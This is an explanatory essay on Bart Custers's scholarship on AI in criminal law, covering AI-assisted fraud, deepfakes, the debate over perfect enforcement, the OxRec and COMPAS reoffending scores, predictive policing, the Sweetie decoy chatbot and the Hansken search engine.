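# Bart Custers on artificial intelligence in criminal law

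## Who Bart Custers is and which AI-enabled crimes he describes

Bart Custers is a Dutch legal scholar who studies how digital technology affects the law, particularly criminal law. He trained in applied physics and law. He has held a chair at Leiden University since 1 July 2019, according to the university's *Bart Custers appointed as the new chair Law and Data Science*, and he heads eLaw, the law faculty's centre for law and digital technologies. Before that he worked largely in government. His staff page, Leiden University's *Bart Custers*, lists four years as an adviser to successive Dutch ministers of justice. It also lists a post as head of research on crime, law enforcement and sanctions at the WODC, the justice ministry's research centre, which he held until 2016.

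Custers's *AI in Criminal Law* (2022), a chapter in a book he co-edited, surveys how criminals and the authorities use artificial intelligence. He divides these uses between substantive and procedural criminal law. Substantive criminal law defines crimes and their sanctions, including whether it is an offence to fake a video of a neighbour. Procedural criminal law governs how the authorities investigate, prosecute, prove and try crimes, including whether the police may search a phone for that video. Custers puts the use of AI by criminals and in choosing sanctions under substantive law, and its use in investigation and evidence under procedural law.

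Custers sets out to use only real examples. Since nobody agrees on a definition of AI, he offers none and limits himself to technology that is "self-learning and autonomous", which mostly means machine learning, software that finds patterns in data. He does not fully keep to either limit. One of his best-known examples of a deepfake was probably not a deepfake, and it is doubtful whether the Dutch probation services' reoffending score, which he also includes, learns anything by itself.

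### Better-aimed fraud

The first criminal technique on his list, A/B optimisation, comes from ordinary web design. A shop shows some visitors version A of a page and others version B, which differs in one detail, such as dark blue text instead of black. Software measures how long each group stays, what they click on and what they buy, then drops the weaker version and tests a new variation. After many rounds the page works much better, and the owner doesn't need to know why. A single comparison is just an experiment, but Custers counts the practice as AI because software usually runs the whole series and can invent the variations itself.

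Like the shop, criminals need people to believe what they see on a screen enough to click or pay. In phishing, they send messages that trick people into giving up bank details; in ransomware attacks, they lock a victim's files and demand payment; in WhatsApp fraud, they pose as a friend or relative who urgently needs money. A mass mailing therefore also shows them which messages people believe. Swindlers have always learned from their failures, but here they can learn from thousands of attempts at once. Custers stresses that this requires no personal data, because the aim is to find out what convinces people in general. Rules on personal data therefore do little to restrict it.

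His evidence for this is thin, though it is a reasonable inference about what a competent fraudster would do. He states that criminals use the approach but names no group that has done so. The works he cites at that point concern banking malware and how people process a phishing email. He also cites Europol reports showing that these crimes are rising, but the crimes could have risen without any optimisation.

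Profiling means using personal data to infer a person's or a group's characteristics or likely behaviour. Custers describes criminals who use it to find people who look wealthy or easy to deceive, for instance from what they read and click on. Profiling also helps criminals recruit money mules, people who launder criminal profits through their own accounts. In CEO fraud, the criminal needs data on two people, because an employee in the finance department receives a transfer order that appears to come from the head of the company. Criminals have long used such lies, and profiling helps them choose whom to deceive.

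Fraud is now the fastest-growing area of organised crime, according to *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), a cybercrime assessment by Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol finds that generative AI lets networks outside the EU quickly write large numbers of personalised stories for victims inside it, and impersonate bank helpdesks and police staff. Voice chatbots pre-screen victims so that human fraudsters can concentrate on the promising ones. Europol describes agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out operations on their own, as a still-developing driver of crime, but expects it to push the threat from online fraud to "unprecedented levels".

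Most of this supports Custers's account, though some of it goes beyond what he described. He distinguished A/B optimisation, which identifies general preferences, from profiling, which identifies personal ones. That distinction is hard to make when a language model writes a different message for each victim. Criminals may not need to gather the data themselves. Europol describes them buying advertisements on large online platforms, which allow precise targeting of victims.

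Europol's fraud chapter doesn't estimate how much of the growth is due to AI, and much of the industrial scale it describes comes from equipment with no AI in it. In October 2025 police in several countries arrested a network of seven Latvian nationals who ran at least 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that each hold many phone cards. The network operated 40,000 cards, and its customers used the service to open more than 49 million online accounts.

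### Deepfakes, and a video that was probably real

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that a neural network has generated or altered so that it passes for genuine. The technology is cheap and takes little skill to use. Custers describes fake footage of politicians saying things they never said, messages that incite people to violence, and pornography altered to show the face of an actress or, increasingly, of someone who is not famous. He also discusses virtual child pornography. He notes that one can argue no child suffers in its making, but it could lead to abuse, and many countries already treat it as a crime under the Convention on Cybercrime and the EU directive on child sexual abuse. Another reason to do so, according to Europol, is that synthetic images make it harder for investigators to identify the real children who need help.

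As a political example, Custers writes that Gabon's president addressed the nation in a deepfake video in 2019 after months in hospital abroad, and that a coup attempt followed. The president, Ali Bongo, had been out of public view since October 2018. In the New Year's address his government released on 31 December, he sat stiffly, spoke in an unfamiliar rhythm and blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had twice run against him, argued that the video was a deepfake. A week after the broadcast, soldiers tried to seize power and cited the strange video as proof that something was wrong.

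Experts at first disagreed about whether the video was a deepfake. In Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), the digital forensics specialist Hany Farid thought that something did not look right, while the detection company Deeptrace Labs believed the video was not a deepfake, though neither would give a definite verdict. Later reports all suggest that it was not one. According to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019), forensic analysis had found no manipulation by October 2019. Custers's source is a *Washington Post* article of February 2020 whose headline attributes the coup attempt to misinformation. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, which cites that article, also says that forensic analysis did not show a deepfake, and attributes Bongo's appearance to makeup, poor health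 and cosmetic surgery. The failure to find manipulation does not prove that the video is authentic, but Custers presents as fact a claim that the forensic work does not support.

The error matters because the true story of the Gabon video illustrates the difficulty of proving existing crimes more than it illustrates a new kind of crime. The harm in Gabon came from people knowing that deepfakes exist, and it required no technology. Once convincing fakes are possible, anyone incriminated by a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage for the dishonest the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to international criminal trials. A commander who appears on video giving an unlawful order may claim that someone cloned his voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, the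 claim can delay the case and force both sides into expensive disputes between experts.

Custers also worries about people who exist only on screens, and a better example of this appeared soon after the chapter. In January 2023, supporters of the military junta in Burkina Faso spread videos in which a woman named Alisha and several others urged the population to back the regime. According to ADF's *Concern grows as deepfakes spread misinformation* (2023), none of them was real. Someone had made them with a commercial video generator, and they mispronounced the country's name.

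### What the law has done since

Custers sorts the resulting legal questions into three kinds. Some concern interpretation, such as what counts as a "computer system" under the Convention on Cybercrime. Others concern whether to criminalise conduct that no offence yet covers, and he gives deepfakes as an example. The rest concern how much data the authorities may collect and process, for example for risk scores, and how to protect the privacy and equal treatment of everyone involved, including non-suspects whose data are used only for comparison.

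AI-assisted fraud mostly raises no difficulty of the second kind. Tricking someone into a bank transfer is fraud, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Sexual deepfakes were harder. In 2022 Custers could only say that they are usually a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, and that they might also amount to insult, libel or slander. Those offences protect reputation, so they fit badly when the maker labels the video as fake. Nobody then believes anything untrue about the victim, but the victim still suffers.

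The EU responded with Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women, which Rigotti, Pasvanti Gkioka and colleagues (2025) compare with the older directive on child sexual abuse in *Overlapping offences, divergent logics*. According to *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes*, Article 5(1)(b) is the first EU provision that obliges member states to criminalise non-consensual sexual deepfakes, which many national codes did not yet do. The offence is producing or altering material so that a person appears to engage in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public without that person's consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. Making such a video and keeping it private falls outside the EU minimum. Member states have until June 2027 to comply.

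In November 2023, before the directive, the Amsterdam District Court convicted a man over a pornographic deepfake of a television presenter under an existing Dutch offence on the misuse of sexual images. Custers had treated the issue as a question for the legislature, but in this case the court resolved it by interpreting existing law.

In May 2026, negotiators for the EU member states and the European Parliament also agreed to ban AI applications that create non-consensual sexualised deepfakes, as The Star reported in *EU agrees to ban AI tools for non-consensual sexualised deepfakes* (2026). The deal still needed formal approval at the time. Such a ban would address the making of the images, which the directive covers only if they are then published.

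### The case against perfect enforcement

A ban on a tool tries to make a crime impossible rather than punish it, and Custers has doubts about how far the law should go in that direction. In *The right to break the law?*, Custers (2023) distinguishes two ways technology enforces rules. Surveillance detects breaches, as when a speed camera registers a car and a largely automatic process sends the fine. Technoregulation prevents them, as when a speed bump slows a driver or software stops a drone from entering the airspace around an airport. Some offenders have always gone free because of shortages of staff and evidence, and both technologies reduce that number, in principle towards zero.

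Custers sees a loss in automatic enforcement. People who live under an unjust rule are often heard only after some of them have disobeyed it, and he gives apartheid in South Africa and racial segregation in the United States as examples. Judges refine the law through the cases they hear, and they hear fewer when a machine settles the matter on the spot. Police and prosecutors now have to ask which offences are worth pursuing, but they have less reason to ask once detection costs almost nothing.

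He explains the effect by analogy with evolution. A species copes with a changing environment because its members differ and natural selection works on the differences. In a legal system, departures from the rules supply the variation, and legislators, courts and enforcers do the selecting. His example is blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and many countries have since repealed. Without such departures, he argues, lawmakers miss the signs that a rule has become unfair, and the system grows rigid and loses public support.

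Although the paper's title suggests a right to break the law, Custers writes that such a right would be an oxymoron and asks only that officers and judges have discretion. They would apply the rule by default and explain any departure from it, and technology could record the departures to keep them consistent. He admits that non-enforcement gives people less legal certainty.

Perfect enforcement might help to weed out bad laws, contrary to what Custers fears. Patchy enforcement may keep bad laws in place because so few people feel their effects. *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, published by Anchoring Truths, raises the possibility that applying such a law to everyone would make the public angry enough to demand its repeal. One of Custers's own examples gives this objection some support. He cites a ban on traffic cameras in Iowa (the newspaper article behind the example reports a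 2018 vote in the state's Senate), whose supporters thought that drivers deserved a sporting chance. Tighter enforcement there produced the political reaction that he fears it will suppress, although the senators were targeting the cameras rather than the speed limits.

The objection is strongest for rules that bother a majority and much weaker for rules that bother a minority, which cannot outvote anyone. In *The Value of Breaking the Law*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier cites an essay that uses Minnesota as an example. The state legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but its sodomy laws had in effect made homosexuality illegal until 2001. If the police had caught every offender while those laws were in force, few people there could have lived openly enough to change their neighbours' minds. The objection is also weak for technoregulation, where there may be no prosecution to be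 angry about. In a discussion of earlier writers on the subject, Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2010) gives the example of Rosa Parks, who would never have got to the front of the bus under technoregulation.

In the same discussion, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain asks whether we would really decline to switch off murder if we could. Custers replies, in effect, that rules differ and that society should choose which ones demand unconditional compliance. This reply defends the argument for contested rules but concedes it for murder. The discretion he wants to preserve is also a problem, because officers choose whom to let off, whereas mutations occur at random. Under his proposal, an officer has to explain leniency, but one who enforces a petty rule only against people she distrusts has followed the default and does not have to explain her choices.

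## How AI predicts crime and reoffending

Custers sees some value in letting data guide judges and probation officers, partly because they can be as biased as police officers. Courts punish partly to prevent reoffending. In evidence-based sanctioning, researchers analyse data on past offenders to learn which sanctions achieve this. Custers compares the court to a doctor, who picks a therapy to suit the disease and, increasingly, the patient. A court would likewise choose among prison, community service, a fine and a training programme based on the crime, its circumstances and the personalities of the offender and the victim.

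Researchers already assess whether programmes work for whole groups of offenders. The US National Institute of Justice rates programmes on a website, and in the Netherlands an expert committee uses such research to decide which programmes to recognise officially. Custers notes that much of this is still traditional empirical research, though analysts increasingly automate it to handle more data.

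The tools that courts use for individuals mostly predict how likely someone is to reoffend, which is easier than predicting which sentence would reduce that risk. In the comparison with a doctor, this is like knowing that a patient will probably get worse without knowing which drug would help. Former prisoners may reoffend more often than people who did community service because courts send higher-risk people to prison, so a higher rate doesn't show that prison increases reoffending.

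### What goes into a risk score

Courts in several American states use COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument, and according to Custers they give its results a lot of weight. He cites a 2016 investigation by ProPublica, whose journalists reported that the scores are based on 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Some questions are about earlier arrests and others are about the person's surroundings, such as whether a parent ever went to prison, but none are about race. The result is a score from 1 to 10.

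The Dutch probation services use a structured assessment called RISC, in which an officer examines nine areas of a person's life, including housing, finances, addiction and attitude. It includes OxRec, a statistical score developed at Oxford University. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an investigation by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, gives the most detailed account of how OxRec works in practice.

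The officer enters thirteen characteristics:

- sex, age, marital status and education
- employment, income and a score for the neighbourhood
- length of detention, and whether the current and any earlier conviction was for violence
- alcohol abuse, drug abuse and mental health problems

Each answer adds to or subtracts from a total. For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and abusing drugs adds 0.4117. A formula turns the total into a percentage chance of reoffending within one or two years, with separate figures for any offence and for violence. For any offence, a chance below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and above 50% as high. For violence, the boundaries are 10% and 30%.

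OxRec's weights come from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009. Before the probation services adopted OxRec in 2018, its developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people and found that it greatly overestimated their risk. They lowered everyone's predictions by the same factor but kept the Swedish weights. OxRec also ranked people less accurately in the Netherlands. In a randomly chosen pair of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, the reoffender had the higher score about 75% of the time in Sweden and 68% in the Netherlands, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

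The officer compares the score with their own judgement and writes a report for the prosecutor, the court or the prison service. That report can affect the sentence a prosecutor demands, the conditions a judge imposes or decisions on early release. In 2023 and 2024, officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year.

According to Custers, such instruments make assessments more structured and objective, can save money and, if they are self-learning, can pick up new trends. But they don't seem to outperform human experts, and they can discriminate. He argues that a model can discriminate even without data on ethnicity, contrary to a common defence, because self-learning software can reconstruct ethnicity from other characteristics without its users noticing.

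### How a score can be both accurate and unequal

In the 2022 chapter, Custers reports that COMPAS seemed to assign systematically higher risks to Black defendants. Custers and Lonneke Stevens (2024) repeat this passage in *Data as Evidence in Criminal Courts*, and add that although COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often, defendants with the same score had the same risk of reoffending whatever their ethnic background.

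An invented example shows how these two seemingly contradictory findings can both be true. Suppose a tool rates people in two groups of 100, and in each group 60% of those rated "high" and 20% of those rated "low" go on to reoffend. Overall, 50% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high | 75 | 25 |
| Rated high, but do not reoffend | 30 | 10 |
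| Non-reoffenders wrongly rated high | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly rated low | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A rating means the same thing in both groups, yet a person in group A who will never reoffend is about four times as likely to be rated high as one in group B, even if no one programs this in. If *h* is the share of a group rated high, the group's reoffending rate is 0.6*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*), because 60% of people rated high and 20% of those rated low reoffend. So *h* must be 75% in group A, where half reoffend, and 25% in group B, where 30% do. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, the designers can't equalize the share of non-reoffenders rated high without changing what a rating means for at least one group.

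So the choice between the two kinds of fairness is a moral one that more data won't settle. The addition by Custers and Stevens improves on the 2022 account, which could leave readers thinking that COMPAS simply exaggerated the risk of Black defendants. But it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, because researchers can only count the reoffending that the authorities discover. If the police watch one group more closely, more of its crime will be recorded, and a score can predict those records equally well for everyone while still overstating how much that group offends.

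### What the Inspectorate found in OxRec

The Inspectorate investigated the probation services between January and October 2025. It read their policies, training material and program code, and interviewed managers, outside experts and five probation officers. To measure the effect of the faults it found, it generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in total, and calculated the score for each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch software did.

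OxRec has separate formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, and the software had swapped them. This gave prisoners lower risk estimates than the correct formula would have, and everyone else higher ones. The software also used a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 for drug abuse when predicting general reoffending, which understated drug users' risk. A third fault, treating people detained for less than six months as non-prisoners, had no further effect because the swap cancelled it out. All three faults had been in the software since 2018.

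Two characteristics from the original model were also missing. One was severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The software treated everyone as free of it, so people who had it got scores that were too low. The other was migration background, which the probation services had left out to avoid discrimination.

Together, these faults meant the software never produced exactly the intended percentage. For general reoffending, it put about 21% of the combinations in the wrong risk category (14.4% too low and 6.7% too high). For violent reoffending, it misclassified about 6%, because the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners differ less there.

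The Inspectorate and the government both describe these figures as shares of "cases", but they are shares of possible combinations of answers, not of real people. The simulation counted each combination once, however rare it is in practice. The swap raised the scores of people outside prison, so if they make up most of the real caseload, the scores may have been too high more often than in the simulation.

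The Inspectorate also objected to how the probation services applied the model. Eleven of the thirteen characteristics were defined differently than in the Swedish data. In Sweden, having work meant earning a wage for at least four hours a month, whereas Dutch officers also counted volunteering and caring for children. The services had never retrained the model on Dutch data, although they had been collecting it since 2018.

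The neighbourhood score and the level of income raise the problem of reconstructed ethnicity. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The responsible minister replied that the score selected people by socio-economic status. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both variables as likely stand-ins for race or nationality, which an agency may use only under strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the predictions. The probation services had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it barely changed the outcome, but the Inspectorate pointed out that such a small effect makes the score hard to justify. The Inspectorate concluded that the current use of both variables was unlawful, though it did not measure whether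 OxRec had disadvantaged any ethnic group.

Officers could depart from the score if they gave reasons, and their final judgement matched it 78% of the time. Two sound assessments should often agree, so this doesn't prove that officers deferred to the score. But the working method encouraged them to defer. The software showed the score and immediately prompted them for a final judgement, without showing which answers had affected the score most. A training podcast told officers that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin.

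The government responded on 12 February 2026 in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The probation services paused OxRec that day. They had already corrected the swapped formulas the previous autumn. They planned to bring the score back after checking all the software and examining the two disputed variables. Until then, officers would rely on the rest of RISC and have colleagues review their advice. The ministry had known of the preliminary findings since mid-2025. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), the government told parliament that it had taken so long to pause OxRec because the services first had to prepare new working arrangements.

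Nobody knows how many people received a different sentence as a result. The government says it cannot reconstruct what an officer would have advised with a correct score. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), it told parliament that it knew of no case in which someone had demonstrably received an unjustly harsher punishment, but such a case may be impossible to demonstrate without that reconstruction.

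The investigation supports Custers's warning about characteristics that stand in for ethnicity, and his doubts about accuracy. OxRec did not show the advantage he expected from self-learning models, because it was not updated with new data after 2016. He did not foresee the swapped formulas. He worried about technology too complex to follow, but OxRec is a sum that its developers had published in full. Anyone with access to the software could have checked it against the publication, but apparently nobody did for seven years.

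### Why fairness may require sensitive data

The treatment of migration background raises the question of whether developers need sensitive data to prevent discrimination. Custers and the computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė argued in 2016 that developers may need it, even though data protection law is meant to keep its collection to a minimum.

They argue that when a model learns from decisions or records that already disadvantaged a minority, deleting ethnicity beforehand leaves the disadvantage in the data. The model then attributes it to whatever correlates with ethnicity, such as the neighbourhood. If developers include ethnicity while building the model, they can separate its effect from that of the neighbourhood. They can then remove the effect of ethnicity, so that nobody has to state their ethnicity when an official uses the model.

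OxRec came close to this by accident. The Swedish model included migration background, and for Dutch use the developers gave everyone 30.75% of that variable's weight, the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background. The Inspectorate criticised this because it makes individual predictions less accurate, and said the proper way to remove a variable is to retrain the model without it. By Žliobaitė and Custers's argument, retraining without migration background could make discrimination worse, because the neighbourhood and income scores would absorb some of its effect. A better remedy would be to retrain on Dutch data that include migration background and then neutralise it. Even then, the neighbourhood score could disadvantage minorities, so the developers would also have to test whether the model needs that score.

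### Predicting places and people

Police forces use similar methods before a crime happens. In predictive policing, Custers distinguishes forecasts about places from forecasts about people. A place-based system uses a map of recorded crime to estimate where the next offences will occur, so that commanders can plan patrols. A person-based system estimates who will become an offender or a victim, including people with no criminal record. Custers notes that such systems may also use social media, and that real-time information lets officers intervene when they are most likely to catch someone.

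Custers advises caution for three reasons. The first is displacement, meaning that offenders may move to streets with fewer police. The evidence for this is weaker than his brief mention suggests. In the study he cites, David Weisburd and colleagues (2006) observed intensive policing of two crime hot spots in Jersey City. They found that drug dealing and prostitution did not simply move to nearby areas, which tended to improve as well.

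His second worry is disparate impact, where a neutral-looking method burdens one group more than others. If the police find more crime wherever they patrol more, they will keep returning to the same neighbourhoods when they follow their own records. The third is tunnel vision, in which officers trust a forecast that is often wrong. False positives are a particular problem in person-based systems because serious crime is rare. Suppose that 100 of a city's 100,000 residents will commit a serious violent crime, and that a tool flags 90 of them along with 5% of everyone else. It will flag 5,085 people, more than 98% of whom are false positives. The ten it misses are false negatives, and officers who rely on the list may overlook them.

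The Dutch police developed their own place-based system, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), in Amsterdam in 2014 (Rienks and Schuilenburg, 2020). According to its entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* (2024), it showed police teams where and when to expect crime. The government explained in *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) that the data came from earlier crime reports. Using these reports limits the feedback problem to some extent, because victims report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby, but it leaves out crimes that people don't report.

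Erasmus School of Law's *The limits of predictive policing* reports that evaluations of CAS found no measurable reduction in crime, while an evaluation of PredPol, a similar system in Los Angeles, was positive. After their own evaluation, the police decided to phase out CAS from 1 December 2025, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* (2025). They also dropped a tool that predicted which individuals would use violence, according to Privacy-Web's *Politie stopt met algoritme*. In that article, the criminologist Marc Schuilenburg complained that nobody had reviewed the tool's risk factors in the ten years since its makers devised them.

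Schuilenburg raises a practical objection that Custers does not. If a system flags sixty people in Rotterdam as dangerous, the police can hardly post an officer at each door for months. But they will get the blame if they fail to act on a warning and someone on the list commits a crime.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers OxRec

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is stricter on predictions about individuals than Custers, who calls for caution. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or a personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. It also does not cover maps of expected crime, like the one CAS produced, because it applies only to predictions about individuals.

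Other AI systems that law enforcement bodies use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending are "high-risk". They are legal but must meet requirements such as those on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The Act originally applied most of these rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this type of system until December 2027 at the latest. Public bodies have longer for systems already in use. In January 2026 the Inspectorate said OxRec would have to meet most of the requirements by 2 August 2030.

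The Inspectorate considers OxRec high-risk rather than banned because an officer makes the final assessment and uses more than the score. This classification depends on officers exercising their own judgement. The more they adopt the score because their training and software steer them towards it, the weaker the case for keeping OxRec outside the ban.

The probation services argue that OxRec is not AI because it does not continuously teach itself. Custers set a similar limit for his own chapter, which covers only self-learning technology. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues reject that particular argument in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (2026). Under the AI Act, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so adapting is optional, and most machine learning systems in use today stop learning once their developers have trained them.

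They find it harder to decide whether OxRec "infers" how to produce its output, which the Act does require. It arguably does, since an algorithm learned the weights from data on Swedish prisoners whose later offending was known. But the method is a statistical technique from the 1970s in which people choose the characteristics and how to combine them, and the algorithm only estimates the weights. A neural network can also find combinations that nobody specified, for example that young men with many convictions form a separate risk group. Even this difference doesn't clearly separate machine learning from older statistics, because some simple spam filters also only estimate weights, and computer scientists call those machine learning.

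Bijlsma and colleagues leave the answer to the EU's Court of Justice. A broad definition of AI could bring much everyday statistics in education, banking and medicine under the Act, while a narrow one would exclude scores that affect a person's liberty, in a field the Act expressly calls high-risk. The Inspectorate considers three other Dutch instruments, which score the risk posed by male sex offenders, not to be AI because people wrote their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt this, since those rules also came out of statistical research.

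The broad reading suits the purpose of the high-risk rules better, at least in criminal justice. A suspect whose score is wrong suffers the same harm whether the formula came from a neural network or a regression. Custers's warnings about bias and accuracy apply to OxRec even though it is not self-learning. But legal coverage alone would not have prevented the faults, because EU data protection law already required the probation services to assess the privacy risks of their risk scores, and they had not done so.

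## Police chatbots, searches of seized data and AI in evidence

Police can also use AI on crimes that are under way or have already happened. Custers starts with chatbots, software that converses by itself. On the dark web, the part of the internet accessible only with special software, criminals run markets for drugs and weapons and admit newcomers only after they have built a reputation. A chatbot could keep up contact with many more of these criminals than an undercover officer can. His most concrete example is Sweetie, a virtual ten-year-old girl created by the Dutch children's rights organisation Terre des Hommes to identify adults who try to pay children for sexual acts on webcam.

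### Sweetie and the missing victim

Custers says such a chatbot must pass the Turing test, meaning that people don't realise they are talking to software. It also must not provoke crimes or learn criminal behaviour itself. A chatbot that learns from the people it talks to could pick up such behaviour from them, much as Microsoft's chatbot Tay began using racist language within hours of its release.

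Custers considers the first condition met, because about 20,000 men from 71 countries contacted Sweetie 2.0, the chatbot version, believing she was real. But the figure comes from an earlier experiment with human operators. According to Terre des Hommes' *Webcam child sex tourism*, published in November 2013, four researchers posed as young Filipino girls in 19 public chat rooms for ten weeks, and 20,172 people from 71 countries solicited them. Leiden University's *Virtual girl leads to arrest of online child abusers* (2016) does mention 15 chatbots in 2013, but it also describes the four researchers and treats Sweetie 2.0 as unfinished. Researchers were still developing the new version in March 2015, according to *Sweetie 2.0 software tackles online child sex abuse* (2015). The figure is therefore evidence that people can pass as a child online, not that software can. The condition is probably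 easier to meet today, since fraudsters already use chatbots to talk to their victims.

The ban on provoking crime is harder to comply with. Dutch law expresses it as the Tallon criterion. *Evaluatie Wet Computercriminaliteit III* (van Uden, Nijhuis and van der Meer, 2025) summarises this as a rule that police may not lead a suspect into an offence beyond his original intent. The Leiden and Tilburg lawyers who studied Sweetie turned this kind of rule into instructions for the chatbot. It could not approach anyone, and it could not encourage sexual contact unless the other person was already asking for it.

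Such instructions suit a chat room where suspects make the first move. They would work less well on a drugs market, where a newcomer gains trust by behaving like the other traders. A chatbot that imitates those traders more convincingly also comes closer to offering or encouraging a crime.

Even without entrapment, prosecutors must explain what crime someone commits against a child who does not exist. The usual answer is an attempted offence. Bart Schermer, one of the Leiden lawyers, compares it to a thief reaching into an empty cupboard. The thief intended to steal and acted on it, but failed only because there was nothing to take. Other attempts fail for a legal reason, because the act would not be an offence even if completed. Schermer's colleague Ilina Georgieva found that 13 of the 18 countries they examined could punish an attempt with a virtual child, because the suspect assumes the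 child is real.

Custers adds that Sweetie led to convictions in Australia, Belgium and the UK. These convictions provide little evidence on whether contact with a virtual child is itself punishable. By mid-2016, Leiden University knew of only one arrest based purely on the chats. In most cases the chats led police to search a suspect's home, where they found illegal images of real children.

The Netherlands was among the harder places to get a conviction, according to Leiden University's *Use of virtual girl 'Sweetie' to fight child abuse problematic* (2016). Dutch courts had already ruled out human decoys. A court in The Hague held that a suspect could not be guilty of grooming (luring a child to a meeting for sexual purposes) if the supposed child was really sixteen or older, whatever the suspect believed. The public prosecution service, the Openbaar Ministerie, stopped using decoys in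 September 2012 because of this ruling (Openbaar Ministerie, 2014). In a letter supporting a change in the law, it wrote that catching groomers had become practically impossible (Openbaar Ministerie, 2015).

Parliament made that change in the Computer Crime Act III, in force since 1 March 2019, which lets police officers pose as minors. In *Amendement van de leden Tellegen en Van Toorenburg*, members of parliament Tellegen and Van Toorenburg (2016) sought to extend the bill to a decoy who uses a technical aid, including a "virtual creation" of a minor. They argued that using such a decoy is not necessarily entrapment, because it need not push a suspect towards anything he did not already intend.

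The police do not control every chatbot that poses as a child. In *Vragen van de leden Becker, Martens en Rajkowski* (2026), the justice minister told parliament that a sexual conversation with an AI chatbot posing as a child is not in itself an offence, though using one to seek advice on abusing a child can be. Treating these chatbots differently from police decoys makes sense if criminal liability depends on intention, because a suspect who falls for a decoy thinks he is talking to a child, whereas someone using a chatbot app usually knows he is not.

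Terre des Hommes itself has given up the method. It concluded that undercover research did not fit its mission and conflicted with its ethical standards, and it changed its approach from 2022, the year Custers's chapter appeared.

### Searching seized data with Hansken

Most digital evidence comes from devices the police have seized, and there is far too much of it to read. Dutch detectives obtained millions of messages when they gained access to Ennetcom, EncroChat and Sky ECC, encrypted phone services popular with organised crime. The Netherlands Forensic Institute built the search engine Hansken to search such large amounts of data.

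Blavatnik School of Government's *The Netherlands* (2026), a survey of AI in Dutch criminal justice, describes how Hansken works:

1. Investigators make an exact copy of each device, called an image, and record who seized it and when.
2. They create a case in Hansken and group the images that belong to it.
3. The software extracts "traces" from the images, such as emails, chats, photos and documents. It labels each one with details like its type, date and sender.
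4. It builds an index, which works like the one at the back of a book. Looking up a word then takes a moment, because the software does not have to read every file again.
5. Investigators search the index and filter the results, and can follow each item back to its place on the original device.

Hansken leaves the images unchanged and logs every processing step. It can process a terabyte in about half an hour, which used to take at least ten hours. Custers values this speed because the first 48 hours of an investigation are often decisive. He also expects investigators to overlook less.

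Custers and Stevens warn that developers may program such search tools to find incriminating material, so that exonerating material in the same data never comes up. Hansken fits this description only in part. Robroek, in *Algorithmic criminal procedure*, describes it as standard, explainable algorithms with "a little bit of AI", and notes that it does not assess relevance or take the suspect into account. Any bias towards guilt therefore comes mainly from whoever chooses the search terms. For example, a detective who searches a suspect's messages for "gun" might find an offer to buy one but miss the suspect's message from the next day, "forget it, I'm out", because it does not contain the word.

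### What the defence may search

The obvious remedy is to let the defence search the data too. Custers and Stevens discuss this through the case of the "Webcam blackmailer", a man tried for extorting men over webcam recordings and for threatening underage girls and spreading sexual images of them. The police had used a keylogger, a device or program that secretly records every keystroke. The defence put forward an alternative account of events and asked for everything the police had found or produced, including full copies of the computers, all the keylogger's results, all the Skype conversations with the victims and the internet connection logs. The defence argued that it could not check how the police had selected and interpreted the evidence without this material.

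The Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused the request in December 2018, calling it a fishing expedition and holding that the defence had had plenty of opportunity to challenge the evidence. Under Dutch law, the prosecution decides which material is relevant and goes to the defence. Custers and Stevens find the request reasonable, and the refusal does put the defence in a difficult position, because it has to explain what it expects to find in data it has not seen. But handing over full copies would have given a man accused of blackmail his victims' private conversations, so the court had reason to want a narrower request.

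Hansken allows a compromise between these positions, since a lawyer can use it to search the data without taking a copy away. Custers and Stevens see a court policy developing along these lines. They cite Amsterdam rulings from April 2018 and April 2021 in cases built on decrypted messages. In those cases, the defence could use Hansken at the Forensic Institute to search the "secondary dataset", a selection from everything the police had seized.

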